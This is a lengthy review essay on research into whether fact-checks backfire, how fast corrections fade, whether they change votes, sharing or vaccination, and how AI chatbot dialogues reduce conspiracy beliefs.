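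In the familiarity backfire effect, a correction strengthens a false belief by making the claim more familiar, even if the reader has no loyalty or motive to believe it. People tend to believe statements they have heard before (the illusory truth effect), and most corrections repeat the claim they deny. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) gives the example of "eating apricot seeds does NOT cure cancer", which makes the link between apricot seeds and curing cancer more familiar. A reader might later remember the link and forget the "not". Like continued influence, this effect should be most likely after a delay and among older people. It should also be more likely with claims that readers first encounter in the correction.

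The illusory truth effect is well established, but experiments demonstrate it with uncorrected claims. A familiarity backfire would occur only if repeating a claim raised belief in it more than the correction lowered it.

### Looking for worldview backfire

Porter and Wood began their work on corrections by looking for backfire. They told the journalism institute Poynter in a 2016 interview that they had expected to find it among both liberals and conservatives. They chose highly controversial politicians and statements, and ran experiments during the 2016 presidential primaries, when partisan feeling was high.

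An early version of Wood and Porter's study covered 36 issues and 8,100 people. Only the correction about Iraq's weapons backfired, and it did not backfire when they asked a simpler question. The 2005 result was probably not pure chance, because the effect reappeared with the complicated wording. But the effect is weak evidence that people became more convinced of anything, because it disappeared when the question changed.

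The final version of *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, in which no correction triggered a backfire. According to the psychology blog Mind Hacks, in *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections moved beliefs significantly towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. People were still more willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other political side.

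One possible reason the corrections did not backfire is that arguing against them takes mental effort. Terry Flynn and Tim Li of McMaster University, who summarised the study for the Institute for Public Relations, note that most people tend to avoid such effort. Students taking part for course credit may have been more willing to make that effort than most newspaper readers, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

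Nyhan and Reifler reported another kind of backfire in 2015, which affected people's intentions rather than their beliefs. Correcting the myth that the flu vaccine can cause flu reduced belief in the myth, but it also made people who were worried about side effects less willing to get vaccinated. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated the experiment with the same methods and questions and found no drop in willingness.

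An older source of the idea is a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime, and both groups reported becoming more extreme. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, adapted the materials for 683 people with firm views and varied whether the evidence favoured deterrence. People who read two studies in favour of deterrence believed in it more than people who read two studies against it, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference was almost the same for supporters of the death penalty (0.96) and opponents (1.02).

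They also showed 1,170 people videos about the minimum wage, and gave 2,122 people evidence on gun control less than two weeks after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects went in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was small enough to be chance. The gun control evidence barely changed anyone's preferred policies, which counts against backfire but also shows that the evidence did little to persuade people on policy. These experiments mostly measured opinions and did not correct specific falsehoods, but arguing against the evidence should have affected opinions in the same way as factual beliefs.

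Nyhan and Reifler then joined Porter and Wood for a 2020 study of Donald Trump's claims about crime. The correction made beliefs about crime more accurate whichever candidate people supported. *Processing political misinformation* also tested Trump's claims and found that belief in them stayed below its starting level after a correction, even among his supporters.

### Repeating a myth to deny it

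The evidence for familiarity backfire began with an unpublished study, which researchers cited for years without being able to check. Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and Norbert Schwarz tested a flyer from the US Centers for Disease Control that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. A 2007 review article, co-written by Schwarz, reported that people who had read the flyer half an hour earlier had less favourable attitudes to vaccination, and less intention to get vaccinated, than people who had not read it.

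The statisticians Kristin Sainani and Regina Nuzzo, who host the podcast Normal Curves, eventually found a draft in an internet archive. On a nine-point scale, readers of the flyer rated the vaccine's importance at 3 on average and the comparison group rated it at 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. The flyer had not lowered intentions to get vaccinated, which averaged 3.2 among its readers and 3.1 in the comparison group. A later version might have had different results, but the draft looked ready to submit to a journal.

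Kenzie Cameron and colleagues tested the flyer in 2013 and found that it reduced misconceptions more than a version that gave the facts without the myths.

The best published evidence for familiarity backfire came from Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*. In their experiment with 120 people, those who read a list of vaccine myths and facts believed more strongly a week later that vaccines cause autism and side effects. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 people in Britain. They used several questions for each belief and added a group that saw only the myths, each labelled as a myth, with no explanation. That group should have been the most vulnerable to backfire, because it saw the myths repeated without being given reasons to reject them. The list of myths and facts reduced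 misconceptions, and no version increased them, either immediately or after a week.

A correction might still introduce a falsehood to people who would otherwise never have heard it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments, with 1,718 participants in total, designed to make such a backfire likely. The researchers chose claims that hardly anyone knew, marked the false ones only with a red cross and the word "FALSE", and waited a week before testing beliefs. The first experiment showed a small backfire, but the three together gave substantial evidence against one. People who had seen only the correction did not generally believe the claim more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

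Repeating a myth when correcting it may even help. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer cite a meta-analysis of ten studies that found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the myth and those that didn't. They also cite later experiments in which corrections worked better when the myth was repeated just before them. Seeing the myth and the correction together probably makes the conflict easier to notice, so readers revise the old belief instead of remembering the correction as a separate fact.

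Researchers still disagree about whether a correction can strengthen a false belief when it appears without the original claim. In an experiment by Autry and Duarte, such corrections increased reliance on the false information, but other researchers found no such effect. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) suggests that the results may differ because Autry and Duarte's corrections were odd. Listeners usually assume that a speaker has a reason for what they say, so an unprompted announcement that the mayor is not a thief may make them wonder whether someone thought the mayor was. The 2023 study did not vary how odd the corrections were, so this explanation is still a guess.

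### How unreliable answers imitate backfire

Researchers often measure a belief with one question. In their review, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer found that 37% of measures based on a single question showed a backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several. Single questions accounted for 81% of all the backfires they found. Averaging several answers cancels out some of the chance variation in each, so a real effect should be easier to detect with more questions, but backfires were rarer.

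One way in which chance creates false backfires is regression to the mean. People who give an extreme answer have often done so partly by accident, and their next answer tends to be closer to the average. The size of this drift depends on the question's reliability, which researchers can measure as the correlation, r, between the answers the same people give on two occasions. If the average answer is 5 out of 10 and answers are equally spread out both times, people who first answer x will answer, on average:

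5 + r × (x − 5)

Now suppose that a correction lowers everyone's belief by exactly one point. The table uses the two reliabilities that Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer chose for a simulation:

| First answer | Average second answer, unreliable question (r = 0.40) | Average second answer, reliable question (r = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The correction lowered everyone's belief, but with the unreliable question it seems to have backfired among people who started at 1, because their scores rose by 1.4 points to 2.4. A control group shows that without the correction their scores would have risen to 3.4, a point higher.

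In the study that linked backfire to inconsistent answers, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested whether corrections strengthen belief in real-world false claims. They asked 388 Americans in one experiment and 532 in another to rate their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, corrected the claims for about half the participants, and asked again three weeks later. They counted a rise of two points or more as a backfire. In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of people who saw a correction backfired on a given claim, compared with 24.0% of people who saw none. No claim in either experiment backfired significantly more often with a correction than without one.

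Differences in reliability between claims explained 37% of the variation in their backfire rates in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Claims that people considered important or believed strongly did not backfire more, contrary to what the worldview mechanism predicts. Average belief in two claims rose slightly after correction, but neither rise was statistically significant. One claim was that testosterone treatment helps older men keep their memory, and the other was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, contains mostly meat. Few Americans would have seen the Marmite correction as a threat to their worldview, and they more likely had no firm opinion and guessed both times they were asked.

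Regression to the mean cannot explain the 2010 results, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once and compared groups formed at random. The greater risk in that design is finding a chance result by searching through small subgroups. If a correction has no effect in any of 20 independent subgroups, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant backfire. A real effect should recur in the same kind of person, but reported worldview backfires have come almost entirely from subgroups that keep changing. These include Republicans with a strong interest in politics, politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, and people worried about vaccine side effects.

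*When Truth Misleads* (2026) reports a backfire rate of 39.3% for ordinary fact-checks and 13.6% for fact-checks adapted to how far readers trusted institutions. It counts any movement away from the truth as a backfire. The lower rate may mean that the adapted fact-checks worked better. But the 39.3% cannot be read as the share of people whom ordinary fact-checks harmed, because some people would have moved away from the truth without seeing one.

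### How the idea outlived its evidence

The backfire effect seemed to explain why some people hold on to false beliefs despite contrary evidence. In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, more than ten years after their government had concluded that there were none. In July 2010, the *Boston Globe* covered Nyhan and Reifler's work under the headline "How facts backfire". ABC News later told its audience that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs. But Nyhan and Reifler's experiments had found a backfire effect in two of five cases, and only among conservatives.

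In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) concludes that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice". Nyhan argues that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but they seldom reach the people who need them, their effects often fade, and politicians keep repeating the falsehoods. Before the 2016 election, among Americans who read an untrustworthy website's article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check. False beliefs can therefore last for years even if corrections never backfire.

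Practical advice changed too. *Misinformation and Fact checking*, an early guide for journalists, listed repeating false claims and using negations among the things likely to make misperceptions worse. But Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* tells readers not to let fear of a backfire stop them from debunking.

The original finding has remained popular nonetheless. Poynter counted 462 citations of the 2010 paper in November 2016, and Sainani and Nuzzo put the total at more than 4,000. Nearly nine tenths of the citations came after Porter and Wood had presented their contrary results, although many will be from papers that dispute the effect. In an interview for *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025), a political scientist still gave backfire as a reason to doubt that correcting misinformation after the fact works. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect”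 real?* (2026) reports that readers of science blogs use the effect to argue that such blogs do more harm than good.

### What can still go wrong

No experiment can prove that a correction never backfires for anyone because, as Guess and Coppock explain, researchers can never observe the same person both with and without it. A few people could move away from the evidence even if opinion moves toward it on average. If that happened often, opinions should vary more among people who received the information than among those who didn't. They found little sign of this for gun control or the death penalty. Opinions on the minimum wage varied somewhat more in one group, but that would also happen if everyone moved in the same direction by different amounts.

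Corrections could plausibly backfire when they come from a hostile messenger, but the evidence for this is weak. Reinero and colleagues found more individual cases of apparent backfire when the correction came from a member of the other party, though chance variation in people's answers could account for much of this. Lee and colleagues found no backfire from openly partisan fact-checkers, even among people on the other side.

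People may be more likely to resist an argument that challenges their values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), some people became more committed to a policy after talking to a chatbot that argued from values opposed to their own. This was a change in attitude, though, not a stronger belief in a false claim.

A correction could also fail on social media by drawing attention to the false claim. Opponents may quote the correction to attack it, which spreads the claim further even if no reader becomes more convinced. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) looked for this effect in reposts on X in Japan of the false claim that vaccinated people "shed" something harmful to those around them, and found that reposts declined. Reposts measure how a claim spreads, but people may still believe a claim they have stopped sharing.

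There is better evidence that efforts against misinformation can do a different kind of harm by making people doubt true information as well. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation can all have this effect. According to the review *From emergence to amplification* (2026), they concluded that people may come to treat all information "with heightened suspicion and skepticism". The review also cites studies in which the harm could outweigh the benefit for people who had not already encountered the misinformation.

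*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) found similar side effects from short videos that teach viewers to recognise manipulation. Some viewers became worse at recognising non-manipulative content, some became less confident in their judgement, and some became more willing to share certain manipulative posts. These effects were typically small. The researchers suggest that viewers may have become too alert and applied what they had learned to harmless material.

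Small losses of this kind can matter because most people see far more true news than false. Suppose 95 of every 100 headlines a person reads are true, and a general warning lowers belief in each false headline by 10 points on a 100-point scale and in each true one by 1 point. Discernment, the gap between belief in true and false claims, improves by 9 points. But across all 100 headlines, belief falls by a total of 50 points for the false ones and 95 points for the true ones, so the person's beliefs become less accurate overall. A correction that explains what is wrong with one specific false claim should carry less of this risk than a general warning, though the findings of Hoes and colleagues suggest that even fact-checks carry some.

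## Whether corrected beliefs last and change what people do

Even if corrections reduce false beliefs and rarely backfire, they may not matter much. A false belief may return within days, and people may accept that a politician's claim was false but vote for the politician anyway. Whether a correction lasts and whether it changes behaviour are separate questions, because a fact-check can stop someone from sharing a rumour today even if they forget it next week, and a voter can remember a fact-check for years without changing sides.

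### How fast corrections fade

*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments from the 2020 US election campaign. They tested 21 widely shared falsehoods, on average 13 days after each first appeared online. Participants saw a falsehood alone, a falsehood followed by a fact-check from the non-partisan American organisation PolitiFact, or neither. The falsehoods raised belief by an average of 4.3 points out of 100, and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5.

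The researchers questioned the participants again at least a week later. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that 48.9% of the effect remained after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks, though the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers had originally reported 66% and 50%, which came from an earlier draft, and a mistake in the computer code had made the two-week effect look statistically clear. The longer follow-up covered only six claims. The correction of a claim that Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their parents kept nearly all its effect, but none of the other five corrections had a clear effect left.

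Coppock and colleagues also cite three other studies that went back to participants later:

| Fact-checks | Time since the fact-check | Share of the initial effect left |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 US election | One week | 49% |
| 2020 US election | More than two weeks | 34% (possibly zero) |
| Four-country experiments | Two weeks | 40% |
| COVID-19 vaccines, ten countries | Two weeks | 39% |
| COVID-19 myths, United States | About five weeks | None detectable |
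| COVID-19 myths, Great Britain | About eight weeks | None detectable |

The study of COVID-19 myths seems to contradict the others. In 2020, the researchers showed people four fact-checks on subjects such as the drug hydroxychloroquine and a rumour that Bill Gates had patented the coronavirus. Belief in the myths fell by about 30% in the American sample and 45% in the British one, but the effect had disappeared by the next survey.

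Timing may explain most of the difference. If a correction keeps 40% of its effect after two weeks and continues to fade at the same rate, about 10% will be left after five weeks and less than 3% after eight. The American survey could only rule out a remaining effect larger than about a quarter of the original, so it could easily have missed 10% of it.

How much of the effect seems to survive also depends on the comparison group. In one of their experiments with little-known falsehoods, Ecker and colleagues asked some people for their beliefs at once and others a week later. These are the average ratings:

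| | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| False claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| False claim, then fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |
| Neither (asked once) | 4.29 | 4.29 |

Belief in the false claim doubled in the week after a fact-check, but how much of the correction lasted depends on the comparison group. Compared with people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check, the corrected group's advantage shrank from 2.37 points to 0.47, so only 20% of it remained. But people who had seen the claim without a fact-check also came to believe it more. Compared with them, the corrected group's advantage fell from 1.96 points to 1.24, so 63% of it remained.

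The follow-up figures from the 2020 election use the stricter comparison, with people who had seen neither the falsehood nor the fact-check. The researchers thought it unethical to leave anyone misinformed, so at the end of the first survey they told everyone who had seen only a falsehood that it was false. The 49% may therefore understate how much a fact-check helps a week later, compared with leaving the falsehood uncorrected.

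### Why the belief comes back

Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) examined how the return of a corrected belief, which they call "belief regression", is connected with memory for the correction. People may have forgotten the correction, in which case someone has to tell them again. They may also still know it but not think of it when the claim comes up, and then a hint may be enough.

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in total. The first used true and false claims about American politicians that PolitiFact had checked. The fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects had largely faded two weeks later. The second experiment used the misleading claims that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the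 police. The researchers randomly varied how long they waited before asking about beliefs again. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* reports that the effect weakened after about five to seven days.

Some participants also received reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate. The reminders did not repeat the fact-check, yet they helped people hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), the research group's summary, explains that people do not necessarily forget the truth, but it stops being "top of mind". The effect of the reminders supports this explanation, because a hint cannot bring back a fact that has left memory entirely. But the reminders might instead have worked by making people more doubtful of any claim.

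People can know more about a fact-check than they can recall. In an experiment reported in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, readers asked to write down everything they remembered of a fact-check reproduced only about 16% of it. But they correctly answered 67% of multiple-choice questions about its details, when guessing would have given 33%. Allowing for guesses, they knew about half of the details. Readers who remembered more also tended to have changed their beliefs more, though reading more carefully could explain both.

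The wording of a correction affects how long it lasts. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, corrections that labelled both the false detail and the true one left people with the most accurate beliefs at the delayed test. Their advantage over the other formats was modest (d ≈ 0.2). Belief in the false details rose again after every kind of correction but stayed below its level in the uncorrected group.

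In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people headlines with "true" and "false" tags that appeared before, during or after reading. A week later, the tags shown after the headline had worked best. This fits the idea that people remember a correction better if they already have a belief to revise.

Repeating the whole fact-check did not help in the experiment on COVID-19 myths. Some participants saw the same four fact-checks in two successive surveys, and the second round worked no better for them than for people seeing the fact-checks for the first time. The long gap between surveys may be the reason. For example, if each correction lowers belief by 10 points and half of the remaining effect fades every week, weekly corrections will eventually keep belief between 10 and 20 points below its original level. With five weeks between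 corrections, only about 0.3 points of the first effect will be left when the second correction arrives. The reminders in Chae, Groeling and Song's experiment worked within two weeks, before the original effect had gone.

Outside experiments, people also keep hearing the false claim. *One Dose Is Not Enough* (Craig and Vijaykumar, 2023) tested the World Health Organization's "mythbuster" graphics about COVID-19 and found that the graphics helped less if people saw misinformation afterwards. A correction that lasts two weeks when people don't hear the claim again may therefore fade sooner during an election campaign.

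The effects of preventive measures also fade. Inoculation, which teaches people to recognise misleading techniques in advance, weakens after about 30 days, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) notes that gains from media literacy lessons erode too without reinforcement. The obvious remedy is brief boosters that remind people of what they learned.

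### Accepting the correction and keeping the candidate

Some people accept a correction but have the same political attitude minutes later, which is too soon for forgetting to be the cause. The falsehood may never have been a reason for their attitude, or it may have been one but something else outweighed the correction.

In the first experiment in *Processing political misinformation*, run in November 2015, 1,776 Americans read four false and four true statements that Trump had made, then learned which were which. Trump's supporters believed the false statements less afterwards, but their voting preferences did not change, although 13 other Republicans were also seeking the presidential nomination. This may be partly because supporters learned that Trump had been right four times as well as wrong four times, and may have found that record acceptable for a politician.

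Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, avoided that problem by correcting a single claim. In September 2016 their participants read an article about Trump's convention speech, which described crime as rising. Some versions added FBI statistics showing a long-term fall in crime. On a five-point scale, Trump supporters' average belief that crime had risen was 4.17 without the statistics and 3.31 with them.

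In other versions, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, dismissed the statistics, and in one he also said that people could not trust the FBI. Supporters who read these versions averaged 3.62 and 3.65, so his objections reduced the correction's effect by a little over a third. Seeing the fact-check also led supporters to rate federal crime statistics as less accurate, at 2.7 out of 4 instead of 3.0. They still changed their beliefs to fit the statistics, much as people who distrust fact-checkers still respond to warning labels.

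The fact-check had no clear effect on how favourably supporters viewed Trump. In the larger of the two samples, their rating fell by 0.21 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.25, so a small drop is possible. In a second experiment, on the night of the first presidential debate, Nyhan and colleagues corrected Trump's claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. Supporters who saw the correction had more accurate beliefs about unemployment in those states, and five days later they were less inclined to say that Trump had won the debate. Their intention to vote for him did not measurably change.

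The crime experiment gives a reason to think that people's support for Trump never depended on this falsehood, and that correcting it therefore could not reduce that support. Participants who read his claim without a fact-check did not like him measurably more than those who read an article about birdwatching.

### When the subject outweighs the facts

In France, false claims did win support. Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020), in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, ran an experiment in March 2017, during the presidential campaign. They recruited 2,480 people of voting age in five regions where the far right was traditionally strong. One group read misleading statements on immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. A second group read the same statements followed by official figures, a third read only the figures, and a fourth read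 nothing. The table gives the differences from the fourth group in percentage points:

| Outcome | Le Pen's statements | Statements and figures | Figures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to vote for Le Pen | +5 | +5 | No clear change |
| Same, among people who had overestimated unemployment among migrants | +8 | +7 | +5 |
| Thinks refugees come for economic reasons | +13 | +7 | No clear change |
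| Agrees with Le Pen on immigration policy | +5 | No clear change | No clear change |

Readers learned the official figures whether or not they had also read Le Pen's statements, and they trusted those figures much more than hers. Distrust of the figures therefore cannot explain why the fact-check won back no votes. The fact-check did roughly halve the rise in belief in Le Pen's argument that refugees come for economic reasons.

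Barrera and colleagues think any discussion of immigration, true or false, makes the subject seem more important, which helps a candidate who campaigns on it. The best evidence comes from the group that read only the official figures. Reading them raised support for Le Pen by 5 points among people who had overestimated unemployment among migrants, even though the figures showed it was lower than they had thought.

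Among people who read nothing, those who thought the refugee situation was worse than it was were more likely to support Le Pen. The figures therefore seem to have reduced her support by correcting beliefs, but raised it more by drawing attention to immigration. If so, a voter can respond sensibly to evidence and still move towards the candidate it contradicts.

The experiment measured voting intentions immediately after reading, and the researchers expect the effects to shrink with time. They also had participants divide real money in two games, one with a random participant and one with a Le Pen supporter. People who had read Le Pen's statements were less likely to give money only to the random participant, so the statements affected behavior as well as survey answers. The estimates for the other two groups were too imprecise to show whether the official figures made a difference.

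### Belief echoes

A false accusation can also continue to affect people's opinion of its target after they stop believing it. The political scientist Emily Thorson found this in three experiments with negative political information, and she calls the lasting effects "belief echoes". They occurred even when the correction came immediately.

Thorson's results suggest that an echo can arise automatically or through deliberate reasoning. A resident who hears the false accusation that the mayor took a bribe may feel a dislike that remains after the correction. Another resident may reason that nobody would have accused an honest mayor of taking a bribe.

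van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, propose a more specific explanation. People who hear an accusation also draw broader conclusions from it, for example that the mayor is greedy and likely to cheat in other ways. A correction removes the bribe, but it may leave those conclusions in place because it does not mention them. In that case, the false claim was the original reason for the attitude, and the attitude no longer depends on it. A fact-checker might do better to address the conclusion too, perhaps by describing the mayor's record on public money.

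Evidence from the 2020 election suggests that echoes are small or rare for well-known people and real rumours. The errata report that a falsehood lowered feelings towards its target by an average of 0.74 points out of 100, and that the fact-check raised them by 0.80. On average, the corrections undid the damage, although a small echo is still possible given margins of error of 0.6 to 0.7 points. The original article reported effects of less than a quarter of a point because a coding mistake had included people who never saw the claim. Chae, Groeling and Song also found no durable echoes after two weeks. An echo should be stronger when people know nothing else about the accused, since a single accusation then makes up most of their impression.

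The same figures suggest that corrections have little effect on attitudes partly because the falsehoods had little effect on them. The fact-checks changed beliefs about 13 times as much as they changed feelings. However, nobody in these experiments heard dozens of falsehoods about the same person over several years, and their effects might add up.

### The cost of spreading falsehoods

Corrections sometimes damage the reputation of whoever spread the falsehood. Ausubel, Davies and Porter (2025), in *The Reputational Penalty*, ran three studies on abortion, a subject on which many Americans have firm views. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and worsened their attitudes towards political figures who had spread misinformation.

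This differs from the results for Trump, possibly because people already knew so much about him. By September 2016, most American voters had a settled opinion of Trump, and someone who already thinks a politician is careless with facts learns little from one more mistake. People learn more from the same mistake when the politician has a good reputation or none. Researchers could test this by attributing the same false claim to politicians with different reputations.

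Fact-checking may also change what politicians say, which would make it useful even if voters never read the fact-checks. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* cites an Italian study of 55 members of parliament, which found that those publicly corrected by fact-checkers made fewer false claims afterwards. The sample is small, and Maldita.es is a Spanish fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

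An American field experiment supports the same conclusion. Before the November 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler wrote to randomly selected state legislators in nine states, warning that being caught making questionable statements could damage their reputations. Legislators who received the letters were less likely to get a negative fact-check or have their accuracy publicly questioned. However, fact-checkers examine few state legislators, so the result depends on a small number of cases.

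The threat presumably works only while politicians expect to lose support for making false statements. A candidate who knew the results from France might conclude that a false claim about immigration was worth making even if every newspaper corrected it.

### Posting and vaccination

Evidence is mixed on whether corrections change ordinary users' habits. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) analysed 20,882 corrections of posts from 17,696 accounts. In the first nine days after a correction, misleading posting was clearly lower than expected on only two days. Those small dips were about as large as one nearly four weeks before the correction, so they look more like ordinary variation than a change in users' behaviour.

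Maldita.es reports a more encouraging result from a 2025 study led by the economist Julia Cagé. After a fact-check rated their post false, users were twice as likely to delete it, and they were also less likely to spread disinformation later. The increase in deletions may be small in absolute terms if few users delete posts, and deleting one post is easier than changing a habit. The two studies' results could also differ because users take professional fact-checkers more seriously than they take other users.

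There is even less direct evidence on vaccination. In *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (2026), van Huijstee and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated too much on whether people think a claim is accurate and too little on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Coppock and colleagues report that 39% of the corrections' effect on beliefs about COVID-19 vaccines remained after two weeks, but that the corrections did not detectably change attitudes to vaccines. Corrections also had the least effect on the most sceptical third of participants, who are presumably the least likely to get vaccinated. The experiment on COVID-19 myths could not observe health behaviour.

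A correction can also change many people's beliefs without changing most of their decisions, because there are only two choices, to get vaccinated or not. Suppose people refuse a vaccine if they think it is more than 50% likely to be harmful, and their beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A correction that lowers everyone's belief by 10 points will change the decision of only the tenth who started between 50% and 60%. If 40% of the effect remains after two weeks, only those who started between 50% and 54% would still decide differently. The same fact-check could therefore persuade more than twice as many people to get vaccinated if they read it on the day they can get the vaccine instead of two weeks earlier.

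## What conversations with AI show about facts without social ties

An AI chatbot belongs to no party, church or family. It has no history with the person it argues with, who can ignore it without losing a friend. If corrections work mainly through social ties, a chatbot that argues from evidence should fail to persuade a committed believer. These conversations are therefore the best test so far of whether the social setting matters more than the facts.

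In a debunking dialogue, an AI answers a person's own reasons for a false belief. Because the chatbot has no tie to the believer, these dialogues can show directly whether a correction needs a social tie to the messenger. They give only indirect evidence on whether ties to other people can block a correction, because the believer still has friends and relatives, who may hold the belief too.

### Answering the believer's own evidence

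Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, started from the problem that conspiracy theorists often know more about their theory than the sceptics they argue with. Two people can also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a general rebuttal will miss many of them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later showed how varied these reasons are in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, where 60% of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory were each made by only one participant.

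In the 2024 experiments, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it in their own words and explained what had convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. Some then debated the theory with the model for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. The researchers had given the model each person's reasons and told it to change their mind. The other participants talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

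In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who debated their theory than in the control group. In the second, it fell 12.3 points more. In both, people who debated their theory lost about 20% of their initial belief. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not measurably risen when the researchers questioned participants again after ten days and two months. The fact-checks in earlier experiments typically lost more than half their effect within two weeks.

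The effect sizes, d = 1.15 and 0.79, look larger than they would in an ordinary sample because the researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. If the standard deviation were 25, a difference of 16.8 points would give a d of 0.67. That is still about four times the average of 0.16 that Stasielowicz found for interventions against conspiracy beliefs.

The researchers had to check the chatbot's claims because invented evidence might have been just as persuasive. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Their belief in it did not measurably fall, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

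These results don't show why the conversations worked. People may have found the evidence convincing, but they may also have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or become more receptive because they felt patiently listened to and taken seriously. The last two explanations would make the effect partly social.

### Taking the conversation apart

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed the possible causes one at a time. In their first study, 1,290 American believers talked to GPT-4 in one of several versions of the original conversation:

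| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gives answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. In two further versions, the researchers measured belief differently, and it fell by 10.3 and 13.3 points.

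In the version without facts, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, it asked participants in its first message to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

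The most useful comparison for testing the social thesis is between conversations with different levels of rapport, as rated by another AI. The version without facts built as much rapport as the standard one but reduced belief only about a third as much. When the AI only gave information, it built far less rapport but used almost as much evidence, and belief fell as much as in the standard version. Across conversations, belief fell more when the AI gave more evidence and cited more sources, but not when it built more rapport. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the experiment.

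The second study had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group, which had a conversation on an unrelated topic. A third group read a single message that answered their reasons, with no chance to reply, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. After allowing for the control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full conversation. Most of the effect therefore cannot depend on building a relationship, since one message leaves no time for that.

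Participants' own explanations also support this conclusion. Those whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. People are sometimes wrong about why they changed their minds, so this evidence is weaker than the comparisons between versions.

The instruction to avoid "facts" removed specific facts, sources and reasoning all at once, so the study does not show which of these mattered most. An AI that insists someone is wrong without giving reasons may also seem evasive, which could have reduced its effect.

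The study also could have missed moderate differences. In the first study, each comparison with the standard version could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 to 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. For example, telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the true change could be anywhere from a 6.1-point decrease to a 2.5-point increase. The results show that apparent neutrality and a friendly format are not necessary for a large effect, though either could still add a few points.

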